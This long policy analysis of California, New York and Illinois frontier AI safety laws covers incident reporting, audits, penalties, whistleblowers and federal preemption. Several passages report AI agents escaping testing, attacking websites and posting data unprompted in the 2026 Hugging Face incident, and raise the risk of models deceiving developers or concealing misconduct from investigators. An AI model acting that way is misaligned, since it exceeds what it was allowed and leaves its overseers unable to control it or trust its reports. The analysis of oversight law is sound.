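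Quarterly summaries can also arrive far too late to help in an emergency. If OpenAI revised its risk assessment after September 20 and filed quarterly, California might not have received the summary until December. Officials could still use it to follow how risks are changing.

Keeping the summaries confidential makes companies more willing to be frank, and a detailed account of an unreleased model's weaknesses could help an attacker. But California and Illinois also restrict access to staff with a "specific need to know," and their provisions on passing information to the federal government mention incident reports but not these summaries. New York expressly allows its office to share both. Arnold and Llerena criticize the restrictions because the federal government would usually lead the response to a national security threat. A summary showing that a model had become much better at developing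 weapons would be of limited use to a state emergency agency that could not pass it on.

### How much should developers have to report?

Arnold and Llerena argue that the present rules require reports too late. Three of the four kinds of incident are reportable only after serious harm or injury, when the government will often know about the event anyway. For the fourth, deception, a developer must first decide whether the event shows increased catastrophic risk, which may take the investigation that a report should prompt. They would make thefts of weights and losses of control reportable even when nobody is hurt. More generally, they would have companies report events that are unexpected, that reveal advanced abilities in fields such as biology or hacking, or that show safeguards have failed. Both 2026 events would be reportable under that approach.

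They also want reports to contain more information. To judge how worrying the Hugging Face attack was, an official would need to know how secure the test environment was, what instructions the models had, how long OpenAI took to notice, and whether there had been earlier signs. A short and plain statement does not have to answer any of these questions. The Carnegie Endowment's *Trust but Verify* likewise concludes that California must ensure "sufficient information on serious incidents" reaches the government.

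One argument against a wider reporting duty is that important reports would get lost among trivial ones. A spokesperson for the Office of Emergency Services told Mission Local that SB 53 was not meant to make AI companies report all their cybersecurity incidents. Writing reports also takes engineers away from fixing the problem, and a company that must report every failure it finds may not look as hard for them. A collection of detailed reports on how models escaped would also be an attractive target for hackers.

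The number of reports seems manageable. If five large developers each had 80 losses of control a year, an agency would receive 400 reports, or about eight a week. Picking out the serious ones is harder and takes staff who understand the technology. *Trust but Verify* lists how to sort incoming reports as one of the choices California still faces.

Setting different deadlines for different events would reduce the burden of reporting. Arnold and Llerena suggest a brief notice during an emergency, a full report afterwards, and periodic reports for events that need no urgent response. The European Union's code of practice already varies its deadlines by severity. According to *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (Zhang, Kodama and colleagues, 2026), developers have two days to report serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, and five days to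 report a serious cybersecurity breach. Under the code, reporting an incident is not an admission of wrongdoing.

California's act has no such protection, which matters most for reports of deception by a model. The company must explain why the event qualifies, which means stating in writing that its model has demonstrated a materially increased risk of catastrophe. The Office of Emergency Services may pass that statement to other state agencies. A company that expects a lawsuit therefore has a reason to conclude that the event fell just short of the definition.

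A wider law would still need a clear lower limit for reporting. In one of the summer incidents that Condon describes, OpenAI's agents found freely available information from the Securities and Exchange Commission, the federal markets regulator, and posted it elsewhere online without being told to. That is a loss of control in the ordinary sense, though a minor one. If legislators only removed the injury requirement, a developer might have to report this as well as an attack by 700 agents on another company. OpenAI has asked California to strengthen the law, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI wants California to toughen the AI law it once fought*, so the main disagreement may now be about where to set that limit.

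## Independent audits

Of the three frontier laws, only Illinois's requires large developers to hire an outside auditor. In September 2026 California enacted two laws on AI auditing, SB 813 and AB 1405, but they regulate the auditors and don't require any developer to hire one. Cooley's *Illinois SB 315 signals next phase of AI regulation* (2026) describes the Illinois audit as a step beyond "self-reported compliance measures," which the other two frontier laws mostly rely on.

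### How the Illinois audit works

A company must "annually retain" an auditor starting on January 1, 2028, or 90 days after it first qualifies as a large frontier developer, whichever is later. The Illinois General Assembly set no deadline for the auditor to finish, so the first reports may not appear until 2029. An auditor who started in January 2028 would have little to examine, because the framework requirement also takes effect on January 1, 2028.

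Auditors don't need a license or the state's approval. They must follow generally accepted auditing standards and have "demonstrated competence," including experience employing or contracting with experts in frontier model safety. An accounting firm with no AI researchers on staff could qualify if it had previously contracted with such experts. The developer decides whether an auditor meets the standard, and the Attorney General could challenge that choice only afterwards.

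Neither the developer nor the auditor may have a financial interest in the other. The developer may pay for the audit, but the fee can't depend on the result. An auditor that owns shares in the developer is clearly disqualified. The act doesn't define "financial interest," so it is less clear whether selling consulting services to the developer also disqualifies an auditor.

The auditor must have access to all materials reasonably necessary for the work, including unredacted versions of the documents the developer has published. To protect secrets, the developer may insist that the auditor read them on its premises, and may restrict note-taking and copying. The auditor's report must contain:

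- a description of whether the developer has "substantially complied" with the requirements;
- any material deviations, the reasons for them, and recommendations for improving compliance;
- a detailed assessment of internal controls, including whether the senior staff responsible for compliance have the authority they need;
- the names of the people who worked on the audit, any conflicts of interest and how the auditor managed them;
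- the audit's methods and the kinds of information the auditor reviewed;
- the lead auditor's signature.

Within 30 days of receiving the report, the developer must publish a high-level summary and a redacted copy, and send the redacted copy to the state's emergency management agency and the Attorney General. Officials may ask for access to the report, but the developer can still redact what they see. The act exempts unredacted audit reports in the state's possession from public records requests. Legislators therefore seem to have expected officials to obtain some unredacted reports, although the audit provisions give officials no right to them.

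According to LegiScan, the House passed the engrossed bill (the text the Senate sent it) unamended, so the final act has the same audit provisions. A developer that fails to have the audit done faces the act's usual fines, but there is no penalty for an auditor who does the job badly.

### Compliance or safety?

The Illinois act requires "an independent audit of compliance with the requirements of this Section." This means checking whether a company followed the law and its own framework, rather than whether its model is safe. Latham & Watkins accurately calls this an "annual compliance audit." Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026) refers to "safety audits of frontier AI models," which suggests a broader test than the text requires.

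Suppose a developer promises in its framework to test whether a model can help a novice make a pathogen, and to add a filter if it can. A compliance auditor would check that the developer ran the test, recorded the result and installed the filter. A safety evaluator would check whether the test was good enough to reveal the ability, and would try to get past the filter. A developer with an easy test and a weak filter could pass the audit and fail the evaluation. The reverse would happen if a developer skipped a promised test on a harmless model.

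In practice the two overlap. The section the auditor checks also bans materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk. If a company says publicly that its model can't help anyone build a weapon, the auditor needs some evidence about the model to judge whether the company has complied. A framework may also promise to keep risks "acceptable," as xAI's now does in substance. The auditor must then either decide what is acceptable or defer to the company, and the act doesn't specify which. Most auditors would probably defer if the company had documented sensible reasoning.

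The audit also leaves out incident reporting, which is in a different section of the act. It covers the framework, transparency reports, summaries of internal-use risks and public statements. An auditor would therefore check whether a company looks for incidents as its framework describes, but wouldn't have to check whether it reported them to the state. This is a serious omission, because the company decides whether an event is reportable. It is also inconsistent, since Illinois will accept a federal reporting rule in place of its own only if that rule requires audits of incident reporting.

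An earlier version of California's SB 813 would have had a new state commission write "minimum compliance standards" and more demanding "advanced safety standards," according to a California State Assembly committee analysis. Legislators dropped the commission and both sets of standards.

### California's rules for auditors

Governor Newsom signed both California laws on September 9, 2026. AB 1405 sets basic rules for anyone who sells certain AI audits, and SB 813 creates an official designation for auditors with more expertise. The Omidyar Network (2026), a philanthropic organization that supported both bills, called them "complementary measures."

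*AB 1405* (CalMatters, 2026) applies to audits of the internal controls, processes or systems that a company needs to comply with state law. California's Government Operations Agency must open a registry of AI auditors by January 1, 2029, and from that date nobody may offer or conduct such an audit without registering. To register, an auditor submits its business details, certifications, standard procedures and a service description of no more than 500 words. There is no examination, and the agency must state that registration isn't an endorsement.

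The rules on how auditors behave are stricter. A registered auditor may not:

- take on a client if it has any interest or relationship that would reasonably be expected to impair its independence;
- evaluate systems or processes that it designed, built or operated for the client;
- assign anyone who, in the previous 12 months, worked for the client in a role with material responsibility for the subject of the audit;
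- let its staff negotiate for a job with the client while they are working on the audit.

An earlier version would also have barred auditors from taking a job with the client for 12 months after the audit. Licensed accountants can satisfy the independence rules by following their profession's standards, and the California Board of Accountancy investigates complaints against them.

Under SB 813, an auditor can apply to become an independent verification organization (IVO). The statute, reproduced in GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026), requires applicants to describe their qualifications and the benchmarks and methods they propose to use. The Government Operations Agency must consider whether an applicant can assess AI risks, has enough technical staff, manages conflicts of interest, and is independent of the companies it assesses. An IVO must report yearly to the agency and the legislature on its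 methods and on changes to its funding that could affect its independence. The agency must write procedures for suspending or removing IVOs for reasons such as conflicts of interest or poor cybersecurity.

The agency has until January 1, 2028 to write the application requirements and criteria, but the law sets no deadline for designating the first IVO. The Governor of California's *Executive Order N-9-26* moved the criteria deadline up to May 1, 2027, and the AB 1405 registry deadline up to December 1, 2027. The ban on unregistered auditors still begins in 2029.

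Using an IVO is explicitly voluntary under the statute, and the office of Senator Jerry McNerney, the bill's author, calls it a "voluntary flexible framework." An early version gave developers a strong reason to volunteer. If a certified model injured someone, the court would have presumed that the developer had taken reasonable care unless the victim proved otherwise, according to the legislative summaries in CalMatters' *SB 813* (2026). Under the final law, an audit that follows a standard identified by the agency is relevant evidence in such a case but doesn't decide it. This is fairer to victims but gives developers less reason to hire an IVO.

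| | Illinois, SB 315 | California, AB 1405 | California, SB 813 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Must a developer hire an auditor? | Yes, if it is a large frontier developer | No | No |
| State's role in approving auditors | None | Registration, compulsory from 2029 | Designation of auditors that apply |
| Fee that depends on the result | Banned | Not mentioned | Banned |
| Auditing one's own work | Not mentioned | Banned | Not mentioned |
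| Who receives the audit report | The developer, then the public and the state in redacted form | The audited company | Not specified |

A proposed California law, the Assure Act, would go further by placing third-party safety auditors in major AI companies. It would also extend the state's rules to more companies and to the development of models (Washenko, 2026, *California bill would place third-party safety auditors in major AI companies*).

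### Are there enough qualified auditors?

If five or six companies are large frontier developers in 2028, Illinois will need only five or six audits a year at first. There appears to be no public count of the firms that could do them. Accounting firms know how to check whether a company has followed its own procedures, but few of their staff can judge a test of a model's ability to make weapons. AI research groups have the opposite problem. Pairing the two would probably produce enough teams for the Illinois audits.

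Safety evaluations are harder to staff, and evaluators depend heavily on the developers. For example, METR's investigation of the Hugging Face attack used about $400,000 worth of access to OpenAI's models, which OpenAI provided free, according to *California is deciding who may verify AI*, an article on the website of Senator Jerry McNerney's office. METR used a model from the same family as one that had taken part in the attack. If models in that family tended to overlook or conceal misconduct, the one METR used could have done so during the investigation. A rival company's model would avoid this problem, but using it could mean sending OpenAI's confidential records to a competitor. Evaluators could run an open-weight model on their own computers instead, though it would probably be less capable.

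The two kinds of work also need different access. A compliance auditor needs test results, records of decisions, and interviews with the staff who made those decisions. A safety evaluator needs the model itself, preferably including a version without its usual safeguards, and enough time and computing power to test it. Illinois law provides for access to "materials," which clearly covers records but may not cover interviews or the model.

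Limits on an auditor's access can matter as much as the auditor's skill, as OpenAI's restrictions on the METR and Redwood Research investigation showed. California's AB 1405 requires auditors to describe any material gaps in their evidence or access, so readers of the report would know about such limits. The Illinois act requires only a description of the methods and the information reviewed, so readers would have to work out what was missing.

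In October 2026 News From The States reported, in *‘Evaluators’ are supposed to keep AI from killing us all*, that lawmakers were "still learning about the job."

### Auditors paid by the companies they audit

In Illinois the developer chooses and pays the auditor, and can hire a different firm the next year. The law bans fees that depend on the result, but the auditor still has an incentive to please a client that might not return. A specialist auditor has only a handful of possible clients, so losing one would hurt it badly.

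The California Senate Governmental Organization Committee's *AB 1405* (2025) records that the bill's author, Assemblymember Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, argued for it by comparing AI audits with financial ones. Investors rely on financial audits every day, but these audits have also failed badly. Arthur Andersen approved the energy company Enron's misleading accounts while earning large consulting fees from Enron. In 2002 Congress barred the auditors of public companies from selling many other services to their audit clients and created a board to inspect audit firms. Neither Illinois nor California has set up routine inspections of AI auditors, although California's agency may investigate complaints.

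The best evidence on this problem comes from pollution control. *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone, Pande and Ryan, 2013) studied factories in Gujarat, India, that chose and paid their own environmental auditors. The auditors often reported pollution just below the legal limit when the true level was above it. For some factories, the researchers assigned auditors at random, paid them from a central fund and had others recheck some of their readings. False reports of compliance fell sharply, and those factories cut their pollution. The experiment changed several things at once, so it can't show how much of the improvement came from the new way of paying auditors.

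Lenient auditing is probably a worse problem for frontier AI than for pollution, because a judgment about a company's internal controls is much harder to recheck than a pollution reading, so a lenient auditor would be harder to catch. Illinois could assign auditors itself, at random, and pay them by charging developers, who already have to cover the cost of administering the act. But random assignment would achieve little if only three or four firms were qualified. For now, the main protection is publication. The lead auditor must sign the report, and critics can read at least part of it.

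### Secrecy and cost

Developers have good reason to worry that audits could leak confidential information. An auditor may see how a company protects its model weights or how a model failed a weapons test, and an audit firm with several clients would be an attractive target for spies. The Illinois act imposes the security restrictions described above, provides for redactions in the published report, and exempts any of the auditor's working papers that reach the state from public records requests.

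Strict security can weaken an audit. An auditor who can't take notes or keep copies will find it hard to justify a critical finding if the developer disputes it. The restrictions could also conflict with AB 1405, which requires auditors to keep the documentation behind their results for at least 10 years. AB 1405 covers audits of compliance with state law, which probably means California law. But an audit for Illinois would examine many of the same controls that a company needs to comply with SB 53, so it might fall under both states' rules.

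There appears to be no official estimate of what an Illinois audit would cost. METR's investigation used $400,000 of model access, which is a rough guide to one part of the cost of a demanding technical inquiry and excludes the investigators' salaries. Even a $4 million audit would cost less than 1 percent of the revenue of the smallest company covered. The audit doesn't have to take place before a release, so it needn't delay one. The time that safety staff spend answering the auditor's questions may be a larger burden than the expense.

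Auditors face costs too. The California Senate Appropriations Committee's *AB 1405* (2025) reports that the Government Operations Agency expected to spend $5 million to $10 million a year under an earlier version of the bill. If registration fees covered all of that and 50 auditors registered, each would pay $100,000 to $200,000 a year. A large accounting firm could easily afford this, but a small research group might not register, in which case California would lose some of the people best able to test a model.

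TechNet objected in Illinois that auditors would lack national standards. The California Chamber of Commerce had called the auditor registry premature for a similar reason at a July 2025 hearing, according to Citizen Portal's *Committee advances bill to register third‑party AI auditors after split testimony* (2025), a machine-written summary. The objection is strong for safety evaluations, because experts still disagree about how to measure many of the risks. It is weaker for the Illinois audit, where the auditor can often compare what a company promised with what it did. SB 813 may help with both kinds of review, since it requires working groups of AI safety experts and engineers from competing companies to help identify standards. If California's agency meets its May 2027 deadline, auditors in Illinois could use its criteria as a guide before their first audits begin.

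## Enforcement, state agencies and whistleblowers

Emergency agencies administer the laws in California and Illinois, and a financial regulator will do so in New York. In each state, only the Attorney General can sue for the main penalties. As of early December 2026, California's Attorney General does not appear to have sought a penalty under SB 53, the only one of the three laws in force. When California sued OpenAI over the Hugging Face attack, it used older laws.

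### The agencies

California divides responsibility for SB 53 among three offices. The Office of Emergency Services (Cal OES), which mostly prepares for wildfires, earthquakes and other disasters, collects incident reports and internal-use summaries through its online portal. The Attorney General takes companies to court and receives reports from whistleblowers, and the Department of Technology reviews the law's definitions. Cal OES can't fine or sue a developer under the law, so if its staff suspect that a company has hidden an incident, they can do little except tell the Attorney General.

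New York's act creates an office within the Department of Financial Services, the state's regulator of banks and insurers. The department has enforced cybersecurity rules on those companies since 2017, so it has more experience than an emergency agency checking how private firms manage technical risks. The office can also write rules. In Illinois, the Emergency Management Agency and Office of Homeland Security shares much of the work with the Attorney General, who receives incident reports directly. Both states' laws take effect in January 2027 and require them to set up their own reporting systems.

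None of the statutes sets a minimum number of staff or requires the agency to employ people with technical knowledge of AI. California's act charges developers no fee and sets aside no money for Cal OES, so the work has to compete with disaster response for money in the state budget. New York and Illinois will charge large frontier developers the full cost of running their laws. If ten specialists cost an agency $250,000 each and five companies shared the bill equally, each would pay $500,000 a year, or 0.1 percent of revenue for the smallest company covered.

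The shares may not be equal, however. Both acts call for "pro rata" shares without stating what the shares should be proportional to. If the agencies use total revenue, Google could pay far more than a company that sells only AI.

### Disclosure statements

From January 1, 2027, a large frontier developer may not develop, deploy or operate a frontier model in New York or Illinois unless it has a current disclosure statement on file and has paid its share of the costs. The statement must list the company's names, its main address, its offices in the state, three contacts and its owners. A private company must list everyone who holds 5 percent or more, or did in the previous five years. A publicly traded company must list only holders of 50 percent or more, so most will have no owners to list.

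Companies must renew the statement every two years in New York and every year in Illinois, or sooner if the information changes materially or the model gets a new owner. Neither state can refuse a statement because a model seems dangerous, so filing one is closer to registering a business than to getting a license.

A company that doesn't file, or doesn't correct false information, faces a penalty of $1,000 a day, plus any share of the costs it owes. The agency can impose the penalty after a hearing, without going to court. A full year's delay would cost $365,000. A company with $500 million in annual revenue earns $1,000 in about a minute, so the daily penalty alone is unlikely to persuade companies to comply. In New York, the Attorney General could probably also ask a court to stop a company from continuing to operate without a statement, because the state's general business-fraud statute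 allows injunctions against persistent illegal conduct.

The penalty clauses contain a drafting error. They apply to a person who operates a "large frontier model," a term that neither the New York law nor the Illinois law defines. A judge would almost certainly read the term to mean a frontier model belonging to a large frontier developer.

### Civil penalties

| | California | New York | Illinois |
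|---|---|---|---|
| Maximum for a first violation | $1 million | $1 million | $1 million |
| Maximum for each later violation | $1 million | $3 million | $3 million |
| Who can seek these penalties | Attorney General | Attorney General | Attorney General |
| No disclosure statement | No such duty | $1,000 a day | $1,000 a day |
| Private lawsuits under the act | Retaliation claims by employees | None | None |

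A large frontier developer risks a fine if it fails to publish or send a required document, makes a prohibited misleading statement, fails to report an incident, or departs from its own framework. Illinois can also fine a developer that fails to have the yearly audit done. In all three states, the amount depends on the severity of the violation.

A $1 million fine is 0.2 percent of annual revenue for a company that only just meets the revenue test, and 0.005 percent for a company with $20 billion in revenue. The European Union can fine the developer of a general-purpose model up to 3 percent of worldwide annual revenue, which would be $600 million for the larger company.

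The fine also looks small next to what a company might gain by breaking the law. Suppose a company with $20 billion in annual revenue, or about $385 million a week, has promised in its framework to finish a test before releasing a model, and finishing would delay the release by a week. If the delay cost 1 percent of that week's revenue, the company would lose $3.85 million, which is more than the largest possible fine for a single violation in any of the three states. The result could change if a court counted several violations.

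These penalties don't apply to smaller frontier developers. California's penalty section begins with "A large frontier developer that fails to publish," and the equivalent sections in New York and Illinois have the same limit. A frontier start-up with $100 million in revenue must still report critical safety incidents, but the Attorney General can't seek a fine under the act if it hides one or lies about catastrophic risk.

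California's Unfair Competition Law provides a partial remedy, because a business practice that breaks another law also violates this one. The Attorney General could probably use it to sue the start-up for breaching SB 53, which expressly leaves remedies under other laws in place. It is less clear whether a private person could do the same. The Unfair Competition Law allows suits by people who have lost money, and SB 53 reserves only its own civil penalty for the Attorney General. New York and Illinois, by contrast, expressly rule out a private right of action under their acts.

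### Who counts as a whistleblower

An agency that can't inspect a company depends heavily on reports from people inside it. California and Illinois protect "covered employees," meaning those "responsible for assessing, managing, or addressing" the risk of critical safety incidents. A researcher who tests models for deception clearly qualifies. An engineer who maintains the company's chips and happens to see a falsified activity log probably doesn't, and neither does a contractor.

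Those outside the definition still have some protection, because California's general whistleblower law covers any employee who reports a suspected violation of the law to a government agency. SB 53 also protects reports of dangers even if no law has been broken. The employee must have reasonable cause to believe either that the developer has violated the act or that its activities pose a "specific and substantial danger" to the public resulting from a catastrophic risk.

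California's whistleblower rules also cover more models than the rest of the act. Their definition of catastrophic risk includes risks from any foundation model, whatever its size. An employee of a frontier developer could therefore report a danger from a small distilled model that the company has no duty to mention in a transparency report. Illinois limits its protection to reports about frontier models.

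California and Illinois both protect disclosures to the Attorney General, a federal authority, a manager, or a covered colleague with authority to investigate. Illinois also protects disclosures to its emergency agency. California's list omits its own emergency agency, Cal OES, even though anyone can file an incident report there, so an employee who used the Cal OES portal to report a danger that broke no law might not be protected. Neither law covers disclosures to journalists.

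A frontier developer also may not use a contract to prevent these disclosures. This rule addresses a practice at OpenAI, which until May 2024 asked departing employees to sign agreements not to criticize the company and told them they could otherwise lose equity they had already earned. Developers must tell covered employees about their rights, either with a permanent notice at work or in writing once a year.

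### Anonymous channels and the burden of proof

Large frontier developers must provide an internal channel for anonymous reports. To use it, an employee needs only a good-faith belief that the information shows a danger or a violation, which is a lower standard than for reporting to the state. The company must send the employee monthly updates on its investigation and any action it has taken in response, so the channel must carry messages both ways without revealing the employee's identity. Officers and directors must see the reports and responses at least quarterly, except for any officer or director accused in a report.

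Anonymity may be hard to maintain. If only four people worked on a test, a detailed report about it would narrow the possible sources to those four. Protection against retaliation therefore matters even when the channel works as intended, and California's protection is much stronger than Illinois's.

Suppose a California developer fires a safety researcher two weeks after she reported a hidden incident to the Attorney General, and says it did so because she had missed deadlines. She must first show that her report was more likely than not a contributing factor in the decision. If she does, the company must prove by "clear and convincing evidence," a considerably higher standard, that it would have fired her anyway, so she wins if the evidence about the deadlines is evenly balanced.

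A California court can order a company to reinstate a dismissed whistleblower while her case continues, and an appeal doesn't suspend that order. When deciding whether to issue it, the court must consider whether her dismissal would discourage other employees from speaking up. If she wins, the court may order the company to pay her legal fees.

The Illinois act has none of these provisions, and it may provide no remedy for retaliation. Its penalty section doesn't list retaliation among the violations, and another clause rules out private lawsuits under the act. A dismissed employee would probably have to sue under the state's general Whistleblower Act, which remains available. The act also exempts employees' reports "made under Section 30" from public records requests, but the whistleblower rules are in Section 20. A court would probably correct the mistaken cross-reference, but an employee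 deciding whether to come forward might not want to rely on that.

New York's RAISE Act has no whistleblower section, but the state's general labor law already protects workers who report a violation of the law or a substantial and specific danger to public health or safety. That law also covers former employees and many independent contractors, whom the California and Illinois acts leave out. It doesn't require an anonymous reporting channel or monthly updates.

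From January 2027, California's Attorney General must publish an anonymized yearly summary of the whistleblower reports the office has reviewed. It will be the first official indication of whether safety staff are using the new protection.

### The GPT-5.3-Codex complaint

The first public accusation under SB 53 came five weeks after the law took effect. In early February 2026, OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model. Chief executive Sam Altman said it was the first to reach the "high" risk category for cybersecurity in the company's Preparedness Framework. *OpenAI disputes watchdog’s claim it violated California’s new AI safety law* (Nolan, 2026) reports that the Midas Project, a watchdog group, accused OpenAI of releasing the model without the safeguards the framework required at that level. These were meant to guard against misbehavior by the model itself, such as deceiving its developers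 or sabotaging safety research.

OpenAI replied that the group had misread the framework. It said the extra safeguards were necessary only if a model combined high cyber risk with long-range autonomy, the ability to work independently for long periods. It said GPT-5.3-Codex had not shown that ability in indirect tests and that its internal experts agreed. The company conceded that the framework's wording was "ambiguous" and said it had clarified it in the safety report released with the model.

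The dispute is over what the framework meant and whether the model was capable of long-range autonomy. Nathan Calvin, general counsel of the advocacy group Encode, found the text clear and thought OpenAI should have either followed it or changed it before the release. On the second question, OpenAI admitted that it had no definitive way to measure long-range autonomy, and the Midas Project pointed out that an earlier, weaker OpenAI model already led global benchmarks for completing tasks autonomously. The company may therefore have needed the safeguards even under its own reading of the framework.

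The first disagreement is serious for OpenAI because SB 53's good-faith exception covers misleading statements but not a failure to comply with a framework. An honest misreading could therefore still be a violation, though a court would probably set a lower fine for it. A judge might also hesitate to punish a company for breaking a rule that could be read two ways, and the act doesn't specify how to interpret an unclear framework.

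The Attorney General's office told Nolan it could not confirm or deny any investigation. It appears to have taken no public action on the complaint since. The same accusation would be harder to make now that OpenAI has a separate framework for SB 53.

### The lawsuit over the Hugging Face attack

California Attorney General Rob Bonta opened a formal investigation of the Hugging Face attack in August 2026 and served OpenAI with a subpoena in late September. His office was also monitoring the wider industry's compliance with California law, according to its *As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena* (2026). Cheng's *Rob Bonta* (2026) reports that Bonta said that month his team was "looking very closely" at OpenAI and Anthropic.

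In his complaint, California Attorney General Bonta says OpenAI responded to the subpoena with "just a smattering of publicly available information," blog posts, and redacted copies of a few dozen messages to outsiders. He sued on November 16, as Barmann reported in *California AG Sues OpenAI For 'Public Nuisance'* (2026). His office's *It’s the Golden State, not the Wild West* (2026) accuses the company of misleading and endangering the public by knowingly developing and testing advanced models without adequate safeguards and monitoring.

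The complaint's caption cites the Unfair Competition Law and the state's public nuisance statute, but not SB 53. One likely reason is that the older laws offer stronger remedies than SB 53, which provides only for a fine. The state wants an injunction, an order to end the alleged nuisance, and disgorgement (giving up money gained through unlawful conduct), according to *California sues OpenAI, alleging its AI agents escaped testing and attacked websites* (2026), an AI-assisted news summary from Headwaters Wire. An injunction could change how OpenAI tests its models, but a $1 million fine probably would not.

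The state also seeks $2,500 from each of the two named defendants for each violation. The total depends almost entirely on what the court counts as a violation. If it counts each of the 80 losses of control that OpenAI admitted, the defendants would owe a total of $400,000. If it counts each of the roughly 17,600 actions that the complaint alleges the attacking agents took, they would owe $88 million. A low limit per violation can therefore produce a larger penalty than SB 53's limit of $1 million.

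Headwaters Wire also reports that the state accuses OpenAI of failing to carry out the continuous monitoring described in its Preparedness Framework. This resembles the broken promises that SB 53 was meant to punish. Under the Unfair Competition Law, however, the state may not need to prove that the framework is legally binding, because it can argue that OpenAI misled people by describing monitoring it did not have. OpenAI disputes the accusation that it was not open about the incidents, and no court has yet ruled on the claims.

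States without a frontier law also relied on consumer protection. The Iowa Attorney General's Office (2026) led the coalition of 15 states that wrote to OpenAI in August. The coalition included Texas, Florida and Pennsylvania but none of the three states with a frontier law. According to the Pennsylvania Attorney General, the coalition argued that OpenAI might have violated consumer protection and data privacy laws. The states told OpenAI to stop the tests that had led to the attack until it could show it could run them safely, and asked for protection for employees who report harmful activity.

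### Are the duties only symbolic?

Critics of SB 53 can object to its requirements as well as its fines, which would be very small for a company that treated them as a cost of doing business. A California State Assembly committee analysis said the law "does not prescribe any particular standards" for what companies disclose. Tyler Johnston, founder of the Midas Project, described the law's demands as "basically just adopt a voluntary safety plan of your choice" and be honest about it. Senator Wiener thinks Newsom should have signed SB 1047, according to Pho's *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks* (2026).

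Defenders of the laws reply that the fine is a company's smallest concern. Outsiders can compare a company's conduct with its published framework, as the Midas Project did within days of an OpenAI release. Its complaint led to national press coverage and a public admission that the framework was ambiguous. But OpenAI is not known to have changed the release, so publicity alone seems to have had a limited effect in that case.

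Lawsuits by injured people could matter more. New York and Illinois bar private suits for violating their acts, but not ordinary negligence suits. In discovery, the stage at which each side must hand over relevant evidence, a victim's lawyers could ask for test results, internal messages and the unredacted framework. The exemptions from public records laws don't by themselves protect a company's own documents from such a request. If the company had skipped a test that its framework required, the victim could use this as evidence of carelessness. Damages for a serious accident could far exceed the fine. These suits usually require that someone has already been hurt, so they work mainly by making companies afraid of future claims.

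Securities law prohibits companies from misleading investors about matters important to the value of their shares, whether or not anyone is physically harmed. A false account of safety practices could qualify. If a company worth $1 trillion lost 1 percent of its value when the truth came out, shareholders would lose $10 billion, or ten thousand times California's maximum fine for one violation. To recover that money, they would have to prove that the company had knowingly or recklessly made a specific false statement. Courts often dismiss claims based on general statements of good intentions, so saying "we monitor every agent continuously" carries much more legal risk than saying "we take safety seriously."

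All of these pressures are weaker when a company's promises are vague. But the Hugging Face case offers some evidence that vague wording in the framework isn't a complete defense, because the state is also relying on OpenAI's public statements about its safeguards. Companies that want customers to trust their models will keep making such statements, whether or not they include them in the framework that SB 53 requires.

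## Federal law and constitutional challenges

Congress could override all three state laws with a single statute, but a president cannot do so by executive order. Since 2025, the White House and members of Congress have tried to stop states from regulating AI. As of early December 2026, no federal statute or court ruling appears to have invalidated any part of SB 53, the RAISE Act or SB 315.

### Why an executive order cannot cancel a state law

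The Supremacy Clause ranks the Constitution, federal statutes and treaties above state law. An executive order is an instruction from the president to federal agencies, not one of these three kinds of law, and state officials don't have to follow it. *Trump Executive Order Targets State AI Laws* (2025), a summary by the law firm ZwillGen, concluded that state AI laws remain enforceable unless a court blocks them or Congress preempts them.

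Congress can preempt a state law in three ways. It can say so in the statute, it can pass a law that conflicts with the state's, or it can regulate a field so thoroughly that it leaves the states no room. A federal agency can also preempt state law by regulation, but only if Congress gave it authority over the subject. The Supreme Court applied that limit to the Federal Communications Commission (FCC) in *Louisiana Public Service Commission v. FCC* (1986). No statute clearly gives any agency authority over how companies train AI models, so the administration has little legal basis for preempting state AI laws unless Congress acts.

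### The ten-year moratorium

In May 2025, the House of Representatives passed a budget bill with a clause that would have stopped states from enforcing most laws regulating AI for ten years. California had not yet enacted SB 53, but the clause would have made it unenforceable until 2035. Senator Ted Cruz, a Texas Republican, led the effort in the Senate to keep the clause. The Senate removed it by 99 votes to 1, but opposition was weaker than it appeared from the vote, because Cruz voted for removal after a compromise collapsed.

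*GOP lawmakers try again to preempt state enforcement of AI laws* (Quinlan, 2025) reports that Republicans were circulating similar language again by November, hoping to attach it to a must-pass bill. That attempt failed too. *Trump Administration Issues Executive Order in Attempt to Preempt State AI Laws* (Klapper, Unikowsky and colleagues, 2025) presents the president's order as the next step after these defeats.

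### The December 2025 executive order

President Trump signed the executive order *Ensuring a National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence* (Federal Register, 2025) on December 11, 2025. It calls for a "minimally burdensome national standard" and, in the meantime, gives four agencies specific tasks against state laws. Andy Jung of TechFreedom, a technology policy think tank, reviewed the agencies' progress in a June 22 commentary for the Washington Legal Foundation (WLF, 2026).

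| Agency | Instruction | Deadline | Known status |
|---|---|---|---|
| Justice Department | Create a task force to sue states over AI laws | January 10, 2026 | Created January 9 |
| Commerce Department | Publish a list of "onerous" state AI laws | March 11, 2026 | Not published by June 22; no later publication known |
| Commerce Department | Deny some broadband money to states on the list | March 11, 2026 | No notice by June 22; states still lacked guidance on the money in September |
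| FCC | Consider a federal disclosure standard that would preempt state laws | 90 days after the Commerce list | Waiting for the list in June |
| Federal Trade Commission | Explain when federal consumer law preempts state rules on AI outputs | March 11, 2026 | Not issued by June 22; no later statement known |

SB 53 would remain in force even if the Commerce Department's list named it. According to Baker Botts' *March 2026 Federal Deadlines That Will Reshape the AI Regulatory Landscape*, the Justice Department would have to sue and win an injunction, which could take months or years. The FCC would also have to show that a law written for telephones, broadcasting and other communications lets it regulate AI developers. The Federal Trade Commission's statement would probably matter least, since it concerns state laws that make models alter truthful answers, and the frontier laws don't dictate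 what models output.

The funding condition applies to the money left in a federal broadband program after states have paid to build their networks, about $21 billion nationally. A legislature might weaken an AI law to keep its share, even without a court ruling. But the Supreme Court has required conditions on federal grants to be clear when a state accepts the money, and an agency can't add conditions that Congress didn't authorize. States joined this program well before the order, so they would have a good case against a new condition.

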